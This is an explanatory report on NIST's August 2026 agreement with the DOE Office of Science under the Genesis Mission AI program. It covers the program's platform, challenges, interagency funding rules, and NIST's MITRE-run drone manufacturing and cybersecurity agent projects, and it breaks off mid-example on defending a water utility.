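# The NIST and Department of Energy agreement on AI under the Genesis Mission

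## What are NIST, the DOE Office of Science and the Genesis Mission?

On August 4, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that it had signed a memorandum of understanding with the Office of Science of the US Department of Energy (DOE). A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of how two bodies intend to work together, and it normally commits no money. This memorandum is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal program that President Donald Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025 to speed up science and engineering with artificial intelligence (AI). NIST said the two agencies will coordinate their work in areas including biotechnology, quantum science and materials.

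### The two agencies

NIST is the Department of Commerce's laboratory for measurement and standards. It does not regulate anyone. Companies and laboratories turn to it because others will accept their results only if everyone uses the same units. In a letter to its measurement service customers, NIST (2026) describes its task as developing, maintaining and disseminating the national measurement standards. A "standard" here is equipment that reproduces a unit, such as the volt or the kilogram, as exactly as current science allows.

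Most instruments are never checked directly against that equipment. Gutierrez (2026) explains in *What NIST's Most Popular Reference Materials Tell Us* that measuring is fundamentally a comparison with a reference. References can form a chain. A factory checks its scale against a weight, which a calibration laboratory has checked against a better one, and so on up to the national standard. NIST calls an unbroken chain of this kind metrological traceability (metrology is the science of measurement).

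NIST offers more than 1,200 *Standard Reference Materials*, products whose composition or properties it has characterized and certified. A laboratory that measures lead in water, for example, can run one through its instrument and compare the reading with the certified value to learn how far off the instrument is. NIST also publishes "documentary standards", which set out an agreed way to carry out a technical procedure. These are voluntary, though NIST says many organizations adopt them.

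The DOE Office of Science funds research and runs very large machines. In its budget request for fiscal year 2027, the office calls itself the nation's largest federal supporter of basic research in the physical sciences. Its grants and contracts support over 21,000 researchers at more than 300 institutions and at DOE's 17 national laboratories. It directly oversees 10 of the 17, according to the university association AAU. Contractors manage these laboratories from day to day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science*. For example, the University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

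Most of the machines are "user facilities", which researchers from universities, companies and other agencies can also use. There are 28, and the Energy Sciences Coalition, a group that lobbies for the office's budget, puts the number of users at more than 40,000 a year. The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2026 Basic Energy Sciences Budget Request* covers five X-ray light sources, two neutron sources and five centers for nanoscale research. A light source is a particle accelerator that produces X-rays intense enough to reveal how the atoms in a sample are arranged. The user facilities also include the office's supercomputers, such as Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

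NIST calls the two agencies' resources complementary but does not list them. The main difference is that NIST has its own laboratories but nothing on the scale of Frontier or the 28 facilities, while the Office of Science does not maintain the national units of measurement or certify reference materials. Its laboratories therefore depend on another organization for the top of the calibration chain. A program that trains AI models on data from many laboratories could use both agencies' resources. Calibration matters because a model trained on data from two instruments that disagree by a few percent will learn a difference that does not exist in nature.

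### The executive order

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Executive Order 14363, established the program. In it, Trump compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and led to the creation of the national laboratories. The plan is to train AI models on the federal government's scientific datasets and to let AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, test hypotheses and automate research.

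Officials usually state the mission's goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That goal is not in the order, where Trump refers only to a dramatic acceleration. DOE added it the same day in a press release, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* noted the difference. NIST has since adopted DOE's wording. The White House has also spoken of doubling research output, which is a looser aim because spending more can raise output.

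Under the order, the Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, carries out the mission within DOE and builds the shared computing system it depends on. The Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership", which includes bringing in other agencies and keeping the work in line with national objectives. Kratsios also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Wright has delegated his part to Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and the Genesis Mission director.

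This division explains why sources disagree about who leads. DOE presented the mission as its own effort at launch, and a year later the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) still described DOE as the leader, "in coordination with" Kratsios. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, also calls the mission DOE-led. But the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the July release in which Kratsios brought in the other agencies, describes it as "led by the White House", and NIST names OSTP as the leader. Both descriptions are partly right under the order, because the White House sets the direction across agencies and DOE does the building. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology, reported in July 2026 that the national laboratories and the Office of Science do most of the day-to-day work.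 The Office of Science is therefore an obvious partner for an agency that wants to take part in the research itself.

The order also contains a timetable. The calendar dates below count from the day Trump signed it.

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 (60 days) | DOE submits a list of at least 20 science and technology challenges |
| 30 days after DOE submits the list | The White House reviews it and coordinates an expanded list with other agencies |
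| February 22, 2026 (90 days) | DOE identifies the computing, storage and networking available to the mission |
| March 24, 2026 (120 days) | DOE identifies the first datasets and models, and plans how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| July 22, 2026 (240 days) | DOE reviews which laboratories and production sites can run experiments under AI direction |
| August 21, 2026 (270 days) | DOE seeks to demonstrate a first working capability on at least one challenge |
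| November 24, 2026 (one year) | DOE sends the President its first annual report, by way of Kratsios and the budget office |

### The Platform

The shared system is called the American Science and Security Platform. In his order, Trump lists six things it should provide: computing, AI agents, simulation and design tools, scientific models, data, and equipment for automated experiments.

The team starts with data. Some of it comes from federal collections, some from companies or open archives, and some is synthetic, meaning DOE's computers generated it. Before a model can make much use of files from an old experiment, somebody has to digitize them, convert them to a common format, describe what the numbers mean and record where they came from. The Office of Science's slides on how the Platform fits together mention "data detectives", whose job is to find out which datasets exist and where.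 Gil told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that making existing datasets ready for AI still required "a huge amount of effort".

Once the data are ready, the team trains a new model or adapts an existing one. The order calls for foundation models for particular sciences. A foundation model learns general patterns from very large datasets, and researchers then adapt it to narrower tasks. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) describes one at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, where researchers drew on 300 petabytes (300 million gigabytes) of data from a particle collider. Gil told the Brookhaven staff that some problems do not suit AI yet, because the data are missing or the methods are not good enough. He wants to give more computing power to teams working on promising problems,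 which have what he called good data scaling laws, meaning that the model keeps improving as it grows and trains on more data.

Computing comes from DOE's supercomputers, commercial cloud services and new machines that DOE is building with companies. The first of the new machines, Lux, a partnership with the chipmaker AMD, came online at Oak Ridge within the mission's first year. According to the Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, the Platform should be able to train scientific models with up to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and run hundreds of agents on long scientific tasks at once.

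The agents use the models to search through possible designs. Checking each design with a full physical simulation would take too long, so researchers also train surrogate models, fast approximations that imitate the simulation closely enough to discard the poor candidates. The remaining designs go to an experiment. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses the next experiment, robots run it, and the result guides the next choice. DOE wants its big user facilities to work in a similar way. One project, SYNAPS-I, builds AI into X-ray and neutron facilities. It aims to cut the time needed to analyze experimental data from months to nearly real time, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026).

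Finally, the results go back into the models. Suppose a team is looking for a new magnetic material. A model proposes a few thousand compounds, agents narrow them down to twenty, robots make the twenty, and an X-ray source measures them. Perhaps eighteen are useless. Those eighteen measurements still show where the model's predictions were wrong, so the next twenty candidates should be better. Officials call this a "closed loop". Brian Spears, the mission's technical director, spoke of a "flywheel effect" in GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). The loop can also carry errors forward. If the X-ray instrument is out of calibration, for example, the model learns from wrong numbers and uses them to pick its next experiments.

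Two projects with Office of Science funding supply much of the Platform. The Transformational AI Models Consortium writes reusable software for preparing data and for building and evaluating models. The American Science Cloud connects the laboratories' computers, datasets and models. A fast network already links the 17 laboratories and 28 user facilities, but they have dozens of different login systems and interfaces, and a researcher who needs an instrument at one site and a supercomputer at another has to deal with each separately. The cloud gives them a common identity system, a catalog of data and models, and software that distributes work among the sites. It also connects to commercial cloud services and leading companies' AI models. The cloud is for open science, but the Platform also has to handle classified work, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of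 DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, pays for its own teams on the Platform.

Berkeley Lab dates the launch of the American Science Cloud to October 2025, a month before the executive order, while GovCIO Media treats it as part of the July 2026 expansion. The project began in October and opened to outside teams in July. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (July 22, 2026), DOE promised the first research teams access to agent frameworks, supercomputers and AI models from industry partners. According to GovCIO Media, 342 organizations gain access this way.

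### Did DOE meet the August deadline?

The most important deadline in the order was August 21, 2026, by which DOE was to "seek to demonstrate" a first operating capability. Gil said in February that DOE was on schedule and would show a minimum viable product, the simplest version of the Platform that people could use, before the end of the year (FedScoop, *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, 2026).

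On June 24, the NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle for flight experiments, and called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". Its engineers had used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to get from design to flight testing faster and more cheaply than usual. A second demonstration dealt with access. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge told FedScoop that her colleagues had concentrated on single sign-on, which lets a partner institution's staff log in to the Platform with their employer's credentials. She described it as an administrative problem as much as a technical one.

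On this evidence DOE probably met the deadline, because the order requires only an attempt on one challenge, and only if Congress has provided the money. This doesn't show that the whole loop was running by August. Aires Tide was a project of DOE's own weapons agency, and the outside teams had only just been selected. The Department of Energy's *American Science Cloud*, the project's official page, describes scientists working with "early prototypes" of its services and says the rest will come "once deployed".

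### From 26 challenges to 33

The Genesis Mission is meant to work on a set of problems called the National Science and Technology Challenges. DOE published the first 26 in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* on February 12, 2026. All of them were in DOE's fields of energy, basic science and national security, and Kratsios said at the time that he wanted other agencies to add theirs. They did so at a summit in Washington on July 22, bringing the total to 33. The current list, in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, sorts the challenges into five groups.

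| Group | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helping Americans Live Longer, Healthier Lives | 4 | Causes of chronic disease; childhood cancer |
| Building American Industrial Strength | 5 | Advanced manufacturing; microelectronics |
| Delivering Reliable Infrastructure and Energy Affordability | 7 | Fusion energy; the power grid |
| Extending the Frontiers of American Discovery | 8 | Quantum systems; autonomous laboratories; new materials |
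| Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats | 9 | Detection of biological threats; nuclear forensics |

Each entry describes the problem, how AI might help, why the agencies involved are the right ones, and the expected benefit. Some set a definite target, such as halving drug development time within ten years, but many do not. Most challenges in the largest group concern nuclear weapons or nuclear materials, which is unsurprising given the list's origin.

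The list grew by seven challenges overall. According to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), some of the new challenges are wholly new and others are parts of older ones. A February challenge on digitizing eighty years of nuclear research no longer appears under its own title. The White House's July release includes a challenge on natural resources that is missing from DOE's list of 33.

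Sources differ on how many agencies are participating. In July the White House gave the number as more than 15, while FedScoop, reporting on the same event, gave it as 20. DOE's fact sheet in November also gave 20, but Wilkinson wrote "around 15" the same week. The figures may partly reflect different ways of counting. The White House's descriptions of the challenges name 14 bodies, including NIST, or 12 if the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is counted as part of the health department and the NNSA as part of DOE.

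The newcomers mostly contribute data and specialist knowledge, and DOE mostly provides computing. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, has records from a national network of cancer centers, and DOE has the machines to train models on hundreds of rare childhood cancers. The National Science Foundation is setting up 20 test beds for Genesis experiments. Such exchanges predate the mission, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has worked with DOE since 2016. Copies of its clinical records and of a large genetic database are stored in a secure enclave at Oak Ridge, where researchers can analyze them on Frontier. That partnership has produced more than 50 scientific publications, along with findings on suicide risk and prostate cancer that are now in clinical use.

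## What did the two agencies agree to?

NIST said in its August 4 announcement that the purpose of the agreement is to use AI to work on the Genesis Mission's challenges, and that the memorandum "formalizes NIST's commitment" to the mission's overall goal. The text of the memorandum does not appear to be public, so the announcement is the main source for its contents.

### What NIST announced

NIST describes the joint work in one sentence, which lists biotechnology, quantum science and materials as examples of areas the work could cover. NIST does not name a project, laboratory or dataset for any of the three.

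NIST gives much more detail about two projects of its own, one in manufacturing and one in cybersecurity, which it will carry out over two years through centers it has set up with the nonprofit MITRE. Neither project falls within the three research areas, and NIST does not mention a role for DOE in either. They count as contributions to the Genesis Mission because their subjects match challenges on the list. The manufacturing center had already launched its project by the time of the announcement, and nothing NIST has published suggests that either project depends on the memorandum.

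These projects are easy to mistake for the agreement. GovCIO Media, for example, said NIST's goal in joining the mission was to develop AI agents that detect and respond to cyberthreats, and did not mention the three research areas.

NIST also says that "additional areas of collaboration" are under discussion, but doesn't say with whom. Bennet (2026), in *NIST, DOE Office of Science Sign MOU to Advance AI Efforts*, took this to mean talks with DOE under the memorandum, which is more likely because the announcement is about DOE. It could also mean talks about further work with MITRE, since the sentence comes straight after NIST's description of that partnership.

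The announcement leaves out most of the practical terms:

- who signed the memorandum, when they signed it and how long it lasts
- whether either agency will spend any money on it
- how many people will work on it
- whether NIST researchers will get computing time or data from DOE, and what DOE's laboratories will get from NIST
- any deadline for the joint work (the two-year limit applies only to the projects with MITRE)
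- who oversees the work and settles disagreements

Some of this may well be in the memorandum. Press releases are short, and NIST wrote this one largely about its own projects. It quotes only one official, NIST director Arvind Raman.

### NIST had already joined in July

Raman was new to the job. NIST (2026) announced his confirmation as its 18th director on July 6. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University.

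On July 22, when Kratsios brought the other agencies into the mission, the White House published statements from their leaders, including Raman. He spoke of "our contribution to the Genesis Mission" and of using private-sector partnerships to apply AI to manufacturing and cybersecurity. He did not mention DOE or an agreement. NIST repeated his statement word for word in its announcement 13 days later.

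NIST had therefore committed itself publicly before it announced the memorandum, which is consistent with its use of the word "formalizes". It is not clear whether the agencies signed the memorandum before the July summit and waited to announce it, or signed it in the first days of August.

In July, the White House also gave NIST a part in two challenges. The first is to build autonomous laboratories that scientists can operate from anywhere in the country, and NIST is to work on it with DOE, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation (NSF). The second concerns biological threats. NIST is one of six bodies that will use AI to combine genetic, clinical and environmental data to detect unusual pathogens sooner and trace their origins.

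These assignments overlap only partly with what NIST announced in August.

| Field | NIST's announcement, August 4 | White House release, July 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Area for coordination with DOE | NIST has a part in detecting biological threats |
| Quantum science | Area for coordination with DOE | Names DOE and the Department of War, but not NIST |
| Materials design | Area for coordination with DOE | Names DOE only |
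| Autonomous laboratories | Not mentioned | NIST has a part, with three other agencies |
| Manufacturing | NIST project with MITRE | Does not describe this challenge |
| Cybersecurity | NIST project with MITRE | Does not describe a cybersecurity challenge |

The memorandum goes beyond the July release in two fields, quantum science and materials. NIST has long worked in both, so their absence in July probably has more to do with how the White House summarized the challenges than with any decision to keep NIST out. Still, the memorandum is the clearest public sign that the Office of Science wants to coordinate with NIST in those fields as part of the mission.

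### What a memorandum of understanding can do

Federal agencies often sign memorandums of understanding, and some have written rules for them. At the US Geological Survey, a science agency in the Department of the Interior, a memorandum is not legally binding on any party, and staff must write it in "very broad and general terms". It is still a formal agreement and should cite the law that allows the agency to sign it. These rules don't apply to NIST, which belongs to a different department, but they suggest that the general wording of the August announcement is normal for this kind of document and doesn't show a lack of interest on either side.

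If the Office of Science decided next year that it had no time for joint work on quantum measurement, NIST could complain, but a memorandum of this kind would not let it make the office continue. Two agencies also cannot use a memorandum to give themselves money or legal powers that Congress has not granted.

A memorandum can make cooperation easier to organize. NIST researchers can already write papers with colleagues at the national laboratories and apply for time at DOE's user facilities, as other outside scientists do. But their managers have to decide whether the agency will share a large dataset or move a team to a new problem. A signed memorandum gives those managers a reason to do so and a counterpart to call. It can also serve as the general framework for later agreements on specific projects.

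The title of a document does not settle whether money changes hands. The Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, publishes a model agreement that is also headed "Memorandum of Understanding", although its whole purpose is a payment. The Department of Commerce's *Reimbursable Agreement* is for cases in which another agency pays a Commerce office for a "detail", which is the temporary loan of an employee. It begins with these clauses:

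- **Parties and purpose:** which agency is paying which office, and for what
- **Background:** why the other agency wants the employee
- **Authority:** the laws under which the two sides may make the agreement

Agreements between agencies usually specify each side's duties, the people responsible, how long the agreement lasts, and how either side can end it.

NIST's announcement covers the model's first clause and a little of the second. It doesn't cite any legal authority or mention a purchase or payment, so the memorandum is probably a general one about cooperation, but only its text could confirm that.

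### How one agency pays another

If the joint work grows, one agency may want to pay the other for something. Congress gives each agency money for its own purposes, so the Office of Science can't simply give part of its budget to NIST. But it can buy goods or services from NIST, usually under the Economy Act of 1932, which lets federal agencies order them from one another.

The Department of Commerce's *Economy Act Agreements for Purchasing Goods or Services* lists four conditions for such agreements. Suppose the Office of Science wanted NIST to certify a new alloy as a reference material, so that all of its X-ray facilities could check their instruments against the same sample. The office would need the money available. It would have to decide that the purchase was in the government's best interest, and that no company could supply the material as conveniently or cheaply. NIST would have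 to be able to do the work itself or through a contractor.

The condition about companies should be easy to meet in this example, because certifying reference materials is one of NIST's main jobs. It could be harder if NIST wanted to buy ordinary computing time from a DOE laboratory, since commercial cloud companies sell that. Time on a supercomputer like Frontier would be easier to justify.

*Economy Act Agreements for Providing Goods or Services* also states that the agency doing the work must recover its full cost, including indirect costs, and may not make a profit. For the alloy, NIST would charge for its scientists' time, the materials, and a share of overhead such as buildings and administration. It could not give the Office of Science a discount, because no law allows an agency to waive full cost recovery under the Act. The buyer can pay in advance or on delivery, according to the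 text of the law in OpenJurist's *31 USC 1535*.

Agencies use the Economy Act only when no more specific law covers the transaction, according to *17.502-2 The Economy Act* (2026), a section of the FAR, the rules for federal purchasing. Some agencies work together so often that they have standing procedures. For example, DOE's order *Reimbursable Work for the Department of Homeland Security* (2006), last revised in October 2024, sets out how DOE accepts, carries out and administers work that DHS pays for directly.

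A payment between NIST and the Office of Science would therefore need a separate order that describes the work and states a price. Neither agency appears to have announced one for the Genesis Mission.

### How other agencies joined

NASA and DHS joined in July by putting forward challenges. Their announcements do not mention a memorandum with DOE, but one may still exist, because agencies do not publicize every agreement they sign.

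NASA presented challenges on two subjects. It wants to develop space systems faster by combining its engineering experience with DOE's computing, and to use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of data from past missions for things scientists have missed. NASA says it is "exploring" how its missions, data and expertise can support the challenges, which is a weaker commitment than the headline "NASA Joins Genesis Mission" might suggest. Even so, NASA has disclosed more about what it might contribute than NIST has about its joint work with DOE.

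DHS joined through its Science and Technology Directorate, also with two challenges. One covers tools that automatically check whether software is safe and secure, including the old and third-party software that critical infrastructure depends on. According to HSToday's *DHS S&T Announces New Genesis Mission Challenges to Safeguard America’s Future*, a reprint of the directorate's announcement, DHS wants to combine AI agents with formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program behaves as intended. The other is the challenge on biological threats, in which NIST also takes part.

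DHS may have had less need of a new agreement than NIST did. Samuel Howerton, the directorate's chief scientist, said it already had a relationship with several parts of DOE, including the Office of Science (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS finds a technology partner in the Energy Department*). He said his colleagues spend a lot of time at the national laboratories, which have the equipment and technical staff that DHS needs. DOE already had procedures for DHS-funded work, so the two departments could start new projects without first putting their intent to cooperate in writing.

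NIST did not attach a dollar figure to its agreement with the Office of Science, though other agencies named sums. An official said at the July summit that the Defense Department was on track to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after, FedScoop reported. NSF announced more than $400 million for test beds and $100 million for datasets that AI models can use.

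The two agencies could still set an amount and a term later, as DOE did with Japan, the mission's first international partner. DOE and Japan's science ministry signed a joint statement of intent in January 2026. They later announced a plan to invest $500 million each over five years, provided that future budgets include the money, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*.

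### DOE's agreements with companies

DOE had used memorandums of understanding for the mission before. On December 18, 2025, less than a month after Trump signed the executive order, it announced that 24 organizations had signed them. Most were technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Another was XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions.

These organizations joined by a different route from NIST. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), each had either answered a public request for information or was already working with DOE or its laboratories on something related to the mission. DOE described them as "interested in collaborating", while Kratsios, in the same release, called the agreements "24 new research partnerships". His description seems generous, because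 the agreements came with no announced projects or sums and some of the organizations were already working with DOE.

DOE did require that anything the organizations produce for the mission be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one type of computer hardware. This matters because the partners include competing chipmakers such as AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. NIST doesn't sell chips or AI models, so the Office of Science has little reason to worry that NIST will tie the Platform to its own products.

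To buy something from a company, DOE generally has to follow federal contracting rules, which favor open competition. But it can order work from NIST under the Economy Act without a competition, as long as the order meets the Act's conditions and NIST does the work itself.

Since February 2026, companies have also been able to take part through a consortium DOE launched for outside partners (*Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2026). Gil told Wilkinson that the consortium had about 40 members in July and about 70 by late November. Industry partners have promised the mission a total of $2.5 billion, mostly in forms such as computing time and access to AI models.

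### What has happened since August

As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have announced a joint project, a transfer of money or an additional area of work under the memorandum.

Gil reviewed the mission's August progress in a Department of Energy newsletter at the end of that month, an early opportunity to mention the agreement, but he did not mention NIST. He did discuss two of the agreement's three fields, describing work at Brookhaven on using engineered biomolecules to extract critical minerals, and $7.3 million from the Office of Science for eight projects that apply quantum technology to particle physics.

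The mission's research program has continued to grow, from 278 projects in July to 297 at 369 institutions by October, according to the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE opened its main funding competition in March, months before NIST joined, so this growth is not evidence that the agreement is working. The lack of news is also weak evidence about whether the agreement will lead to anything, because four months is a short time for two agencies to choose and staff joint projects.

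## What are NIST's two projects, in manufacturing and cybersecurity?

NIST's contributions to the Genesis Mission are two projects, one to scale up drone production and one on AI agents that defend critical infrastructure against hackers. Both belong to centers that NIST set up with MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, more than seven months before NIST announced its agreement with the Office of Science.

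### The two MITRE centers

On December 22, 2025, NIST announced a $20 million award to establish two AI Economic Security Centers, one for manufacturing productivity and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberthreats. It presented them as a way to carry out its own technology strategy and the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It did not mention the Genesis Mission, which Trump had launched four weeks earlier.

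NIST said it would rely on "existing resources", so the $20 million probably came from its current budget rather than a new appropriation. It has not published how the centers divide the money. An even split over two years would give each center $5 million a year. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year with overhead, that would pay for 20 engineers at each center and leave nothing for a factory. The centers will probably have to test their ideas on companies' production lines and networks.

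MITRE operates both centers. It also manages NIST's federally funded research center for cybersecurity, founded in 2014, according to Manufacturing Dive. MITRE (2025) said the new centers would draw on its AI laboratory, its Federal AI Sandbox (a computing system on which government teams can build and test AI) and three public tools. ATT&CK catalogs methods of attacking ordinary computer systems, ATLAS catalogs methods of attacking AI systems, and CALDERA is software that imitates an attacker so that defenders can practice. All three suit the cybersecurity center, and MITRE listed nothing as specific for manufacturing.

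In CyberScoop's *NIST, MITRE announce $20 million research effort on AI cybersecurity*, Brian Abe, who directs MITRE's national cybersecurity division, said the goal was an exponential impact within three years. In August 2026, NIST gave a shorter timescale, describing both projects as "two-year sprints", though the projects may be shorter than the centers' overall program. NIST has not said when the two years began, so the sprints could end in December 2027, counting from the award, or in August 2028, counting from the Genesis announcement.

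Little else is public. In December 2025 NIST had not said where the centers would be, and it gave Cybersecurity Dive no examples of what the cybersecurity center would work on. A spokesperson said only that NIST and MITRE would concentrate on areas where joint development and pilot tests could have a large effect on adoption. Abe mentioned industry partners but named none. As of early December 2026, neither center appears to have published its location, any industry partners or any results, and the drone project is the only specific work NIST has announced at either center.

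NIST is also planning an AI for Resilient Manufacturing Institute, separate from the MITRE centers. It would join Manufacturing USA, a network of public-private institutes that each specialize in one area of production technology. In its funding notice, NIST anticipates spending up to $70 million over five years, if the federal money is available, and expects at least as much from nonfederal sources. NIST's share could average up to $14 million a year, compared with $10 million for the two MITRE centers combined if their award lasts two years. NIST said in December 2025 that it would name a winner "in the coming months". The institute was not among the 17 listed in *Accelerating Advanced Manufacturing* (Lin, 2026) the following June.

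### AI on a production line

NIST says the manufacturing center uses "human in the loop" robotics and autonomous systems to make customizable products at competitive cost. A human in the loop is a person who approves or corrects a machine's decisions as it works. NIST has not described the drone line, but other work in the field suggests how one might operate.

The robots have to be easy to switch between tasks. With a conventional industrial robot, engineers build fixtures to hold each part in an exact position, program the arm for that part, and fence it off to protect workers. This makes sense for a carmaker that needs the same weld a million times, but much less for a drone maker that changes its camera mount every few months. Saidi (2026), in *The NIST Measurement Science for Robotics and Autonomous Systems (MSRAS) Program*, notes that 74% of US manufacturers have fewer than 20 employees,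 and that robots have mostly benefited large firms. NIST wants robots that a small company can program itself and that can work safely next to people.

The plant also needs a digital twin, a computer model of the production line that sensors keep up to date. Engineers or an AI agent can try a change on the twin before risking it on the real machines.

Suppose a robot presses motors onto the arms of a drone, and a camera shows that the share of crooked motors has risen from 1% to 4% since the morning. An agent searches the plant's records and finds that the trouble began with a new batch of motors, whose shafts are slightly thicker. It tries a slower pressing speed on the twin, where the fault rate falls back to 1% but output drops by 3%. The agent proposes the change to the shift engineer, who may accept it, or may decline because they know the supplier can replace the batch by the afternoon.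 If the engineer accepts, the agent changes the robot's settings and keeps checking the camera's results.

A separate NIST research project takes a similar approach, treating AI, people and digital twins as parts of one closed-loop manufacturing system. Its researchers are developing datasets, tools and benchmarks to assess whether such systems are trustworthy. A twin with outdated data, for example, can lead an AI agent to recommend a setting that works only in the model.

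Inspectors can also run short of time. If an inspector spends six minutes on each drone, 1,000 drones a month take 100 hours and 10,000 take 1,000 hours. A camera system that passes the clear cases and refers the doubtful 5% to a person would cut inspectors' time for 10,000 drones to 50 hours. The company would rely on the camera for the other 95%, and would need to check a sample of those by hand to find out how often the camera is wrong.

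Saidi lists two further obstacles, a shortage of data for training robots and a lack of safety standards for "physical AI" (AI that controls machines). NIST works on both outside the MITRE center. It has published a dataset of manufactured objects and assemblies for training robots, and its measurements support the safety rules for robots that share a workspace with people.

### Can drone production grow tenfold in two years?

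The drone project covers both civilian and military drones. NIST's goal is to use AI to scale up "production capabilities" tenfold in two years.

To grow tenfold in 24 months at a steady rate, capacity would have to rise about 10% a month, doubling about every seven months. Factories rarely grow so smoothly. If the team spends the first year installing equipment and only doubles capacity, it will need a fivefold increase in the second year, or about 14% a month.

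NIST has not published a baseline, so the goal could be easy or very hard. A workshop that makes 100 drones a month would need to reach 1,000, which an experienced manufacturer could probably manage with ordinary tools. A plant that makes 10,000 a month would need to reach 100,000, or 1.2 million a year. It's also unclear whether NIST means one plant, several companies or the whole country.

The word "capabilities" is also ambiguous, because a plant may be able to build far more drones than it has parts or orders for. And a company could reach the target without AI by buying nine more production lines like its existing one. To credit AI with the increase, the center would have to report output per line or per hour of labor, along with the cost of each drone and the share that fail inspection.

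A production line is only as fast as its slowest station. Suppose a drone takes 20 minutes to assemble, 10 to calibrate and 15 to test-fly, with one station for each step. The line produces three drones an hour. If robots make assembly ten times faster, cutting it to two minutes, the flight test becomes the slowest step and output rises by only a third, to four an hour. For a tenfold increase in output, to 30 an hour, the company would also need eight test stations and five calibration stations.

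A shortage of parts could also hold the project back. A drone with four rotors needs four motors, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 drones a month means buying 40,000 motors a month instead of 4,000. Battery purchases would also have to grow tenfold. Many components of American drones come from abroad, and federal law bars the military from buying drones with certain Chinese-made parts. Better assembly robots would not solve a parts shortage, but an agent could help in smaller ways, such as by finding another supplier or adjusting the line to a substitute part.

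Assembly may be the easiest problem to solve. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a fully optimized first-person-view drone, a small drone that the pilot steers through a video feed, has roughly ten parts. A car has about 30,000. The article concludes that assembling a billion such drones would take about 1% of the capacity of American car plants. Its figures actually give about 3%, which is still small. Larger drones have many more parts, so the comparison may not hold for whatever NIST's partners are building.

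A faster production line does not speed up certification, since a military customer may still want to test every batch and approve every change of component. Saidi's program at NIST has developed more than 30 tests for small drones, in which a pilot flies set paths through open, obstructed or confined spaces and identifies objects along the way. NIST designed them to help emergency services compare drones and measure pilots' skill. A drone maker could use some of them to check finished products, though NIST has not said that the new project will use them.

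Money becomes a problem when the project moves from a prototype to commercial production. Lin calls this scale-up stage the "mountain", which often requires expensive facilities, and distinguishes it from the earlier "valley of death" between a laboratory demonstration and a prototype. The tenfold goal requires scaling up, but $20 million for two centers is closer to a prototype budget. The project could still succeed if a manufacturer pays for the plant and the center contributes software and engineering.

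At least one other group is working on the same problem. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Foundry, Carnegie Mellon and American Drone Manufacturers Launch Initiative*, from July 2026, describes a set of robotics, inspection and testing tools that several drone makers can share instead of each developing its own. The initiative draws on more than $50 million of the university's investments and starts with two companies, ViDARR and Envision Technology, which both supply the Department of War. Robert Szczerba, whose company Carnegie Foundry is a partner, said the country has a drone manufacturing problem, not a drone innovation problem. The partners have not announced any link to the MITRE center.

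### How well does the drone project fit the manufacturing challenge?

NIST says the drone project aligns with the Genesis challenge "Reenvisioning Advanced Manufacturing and Industrial Productivity". The two share some methods. For the challenge, the Department of Energy calls for AI agents, digital twins and automated decision support with a human in the loop.

DOE, however, is mainly concerned with getting new materials and processes from the laboratory to the market, and it expects the benefits in chemicals, materials and energy technology. It does not mention drones or robots. DOE bases its case for the challenge on its own national laboratories and does not name NIST. The laboratories have expertise in chemistry and materials, facilities for making and analyzing samples, supercomputers, and data from industrial partners.

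The drone project therefore fits the challenge's title better than it fits DOE's description of the challenge. The project and the description could overlap in the supply of parts. For example, if a DOE laboratory found a cheaper way to make the magnets in electric motors, that work would fit the description and help a drone plant. Neither agency has announced work of this kind.

### How AI agents could defend a water utility

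The cybersecurity center is meant to speed up the development and adoption of agents for "ultra-high-speed" detection and repair. NIST wants the agents to protect power grids, telecommunications, water treatment, finance and healthcare. GovCIO Media described the center's job as evaluating agents, but NIST's December announcement also included developing them.

An attacker who has stolen a contractor's password might log in to a water utility's systems at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address and open the program that controls the pumps. Monitoring software, which collects records of logins, network traffic and commands to equipment, could then flag the contractor's account. Utilities can already buy software that does this kind of detection.

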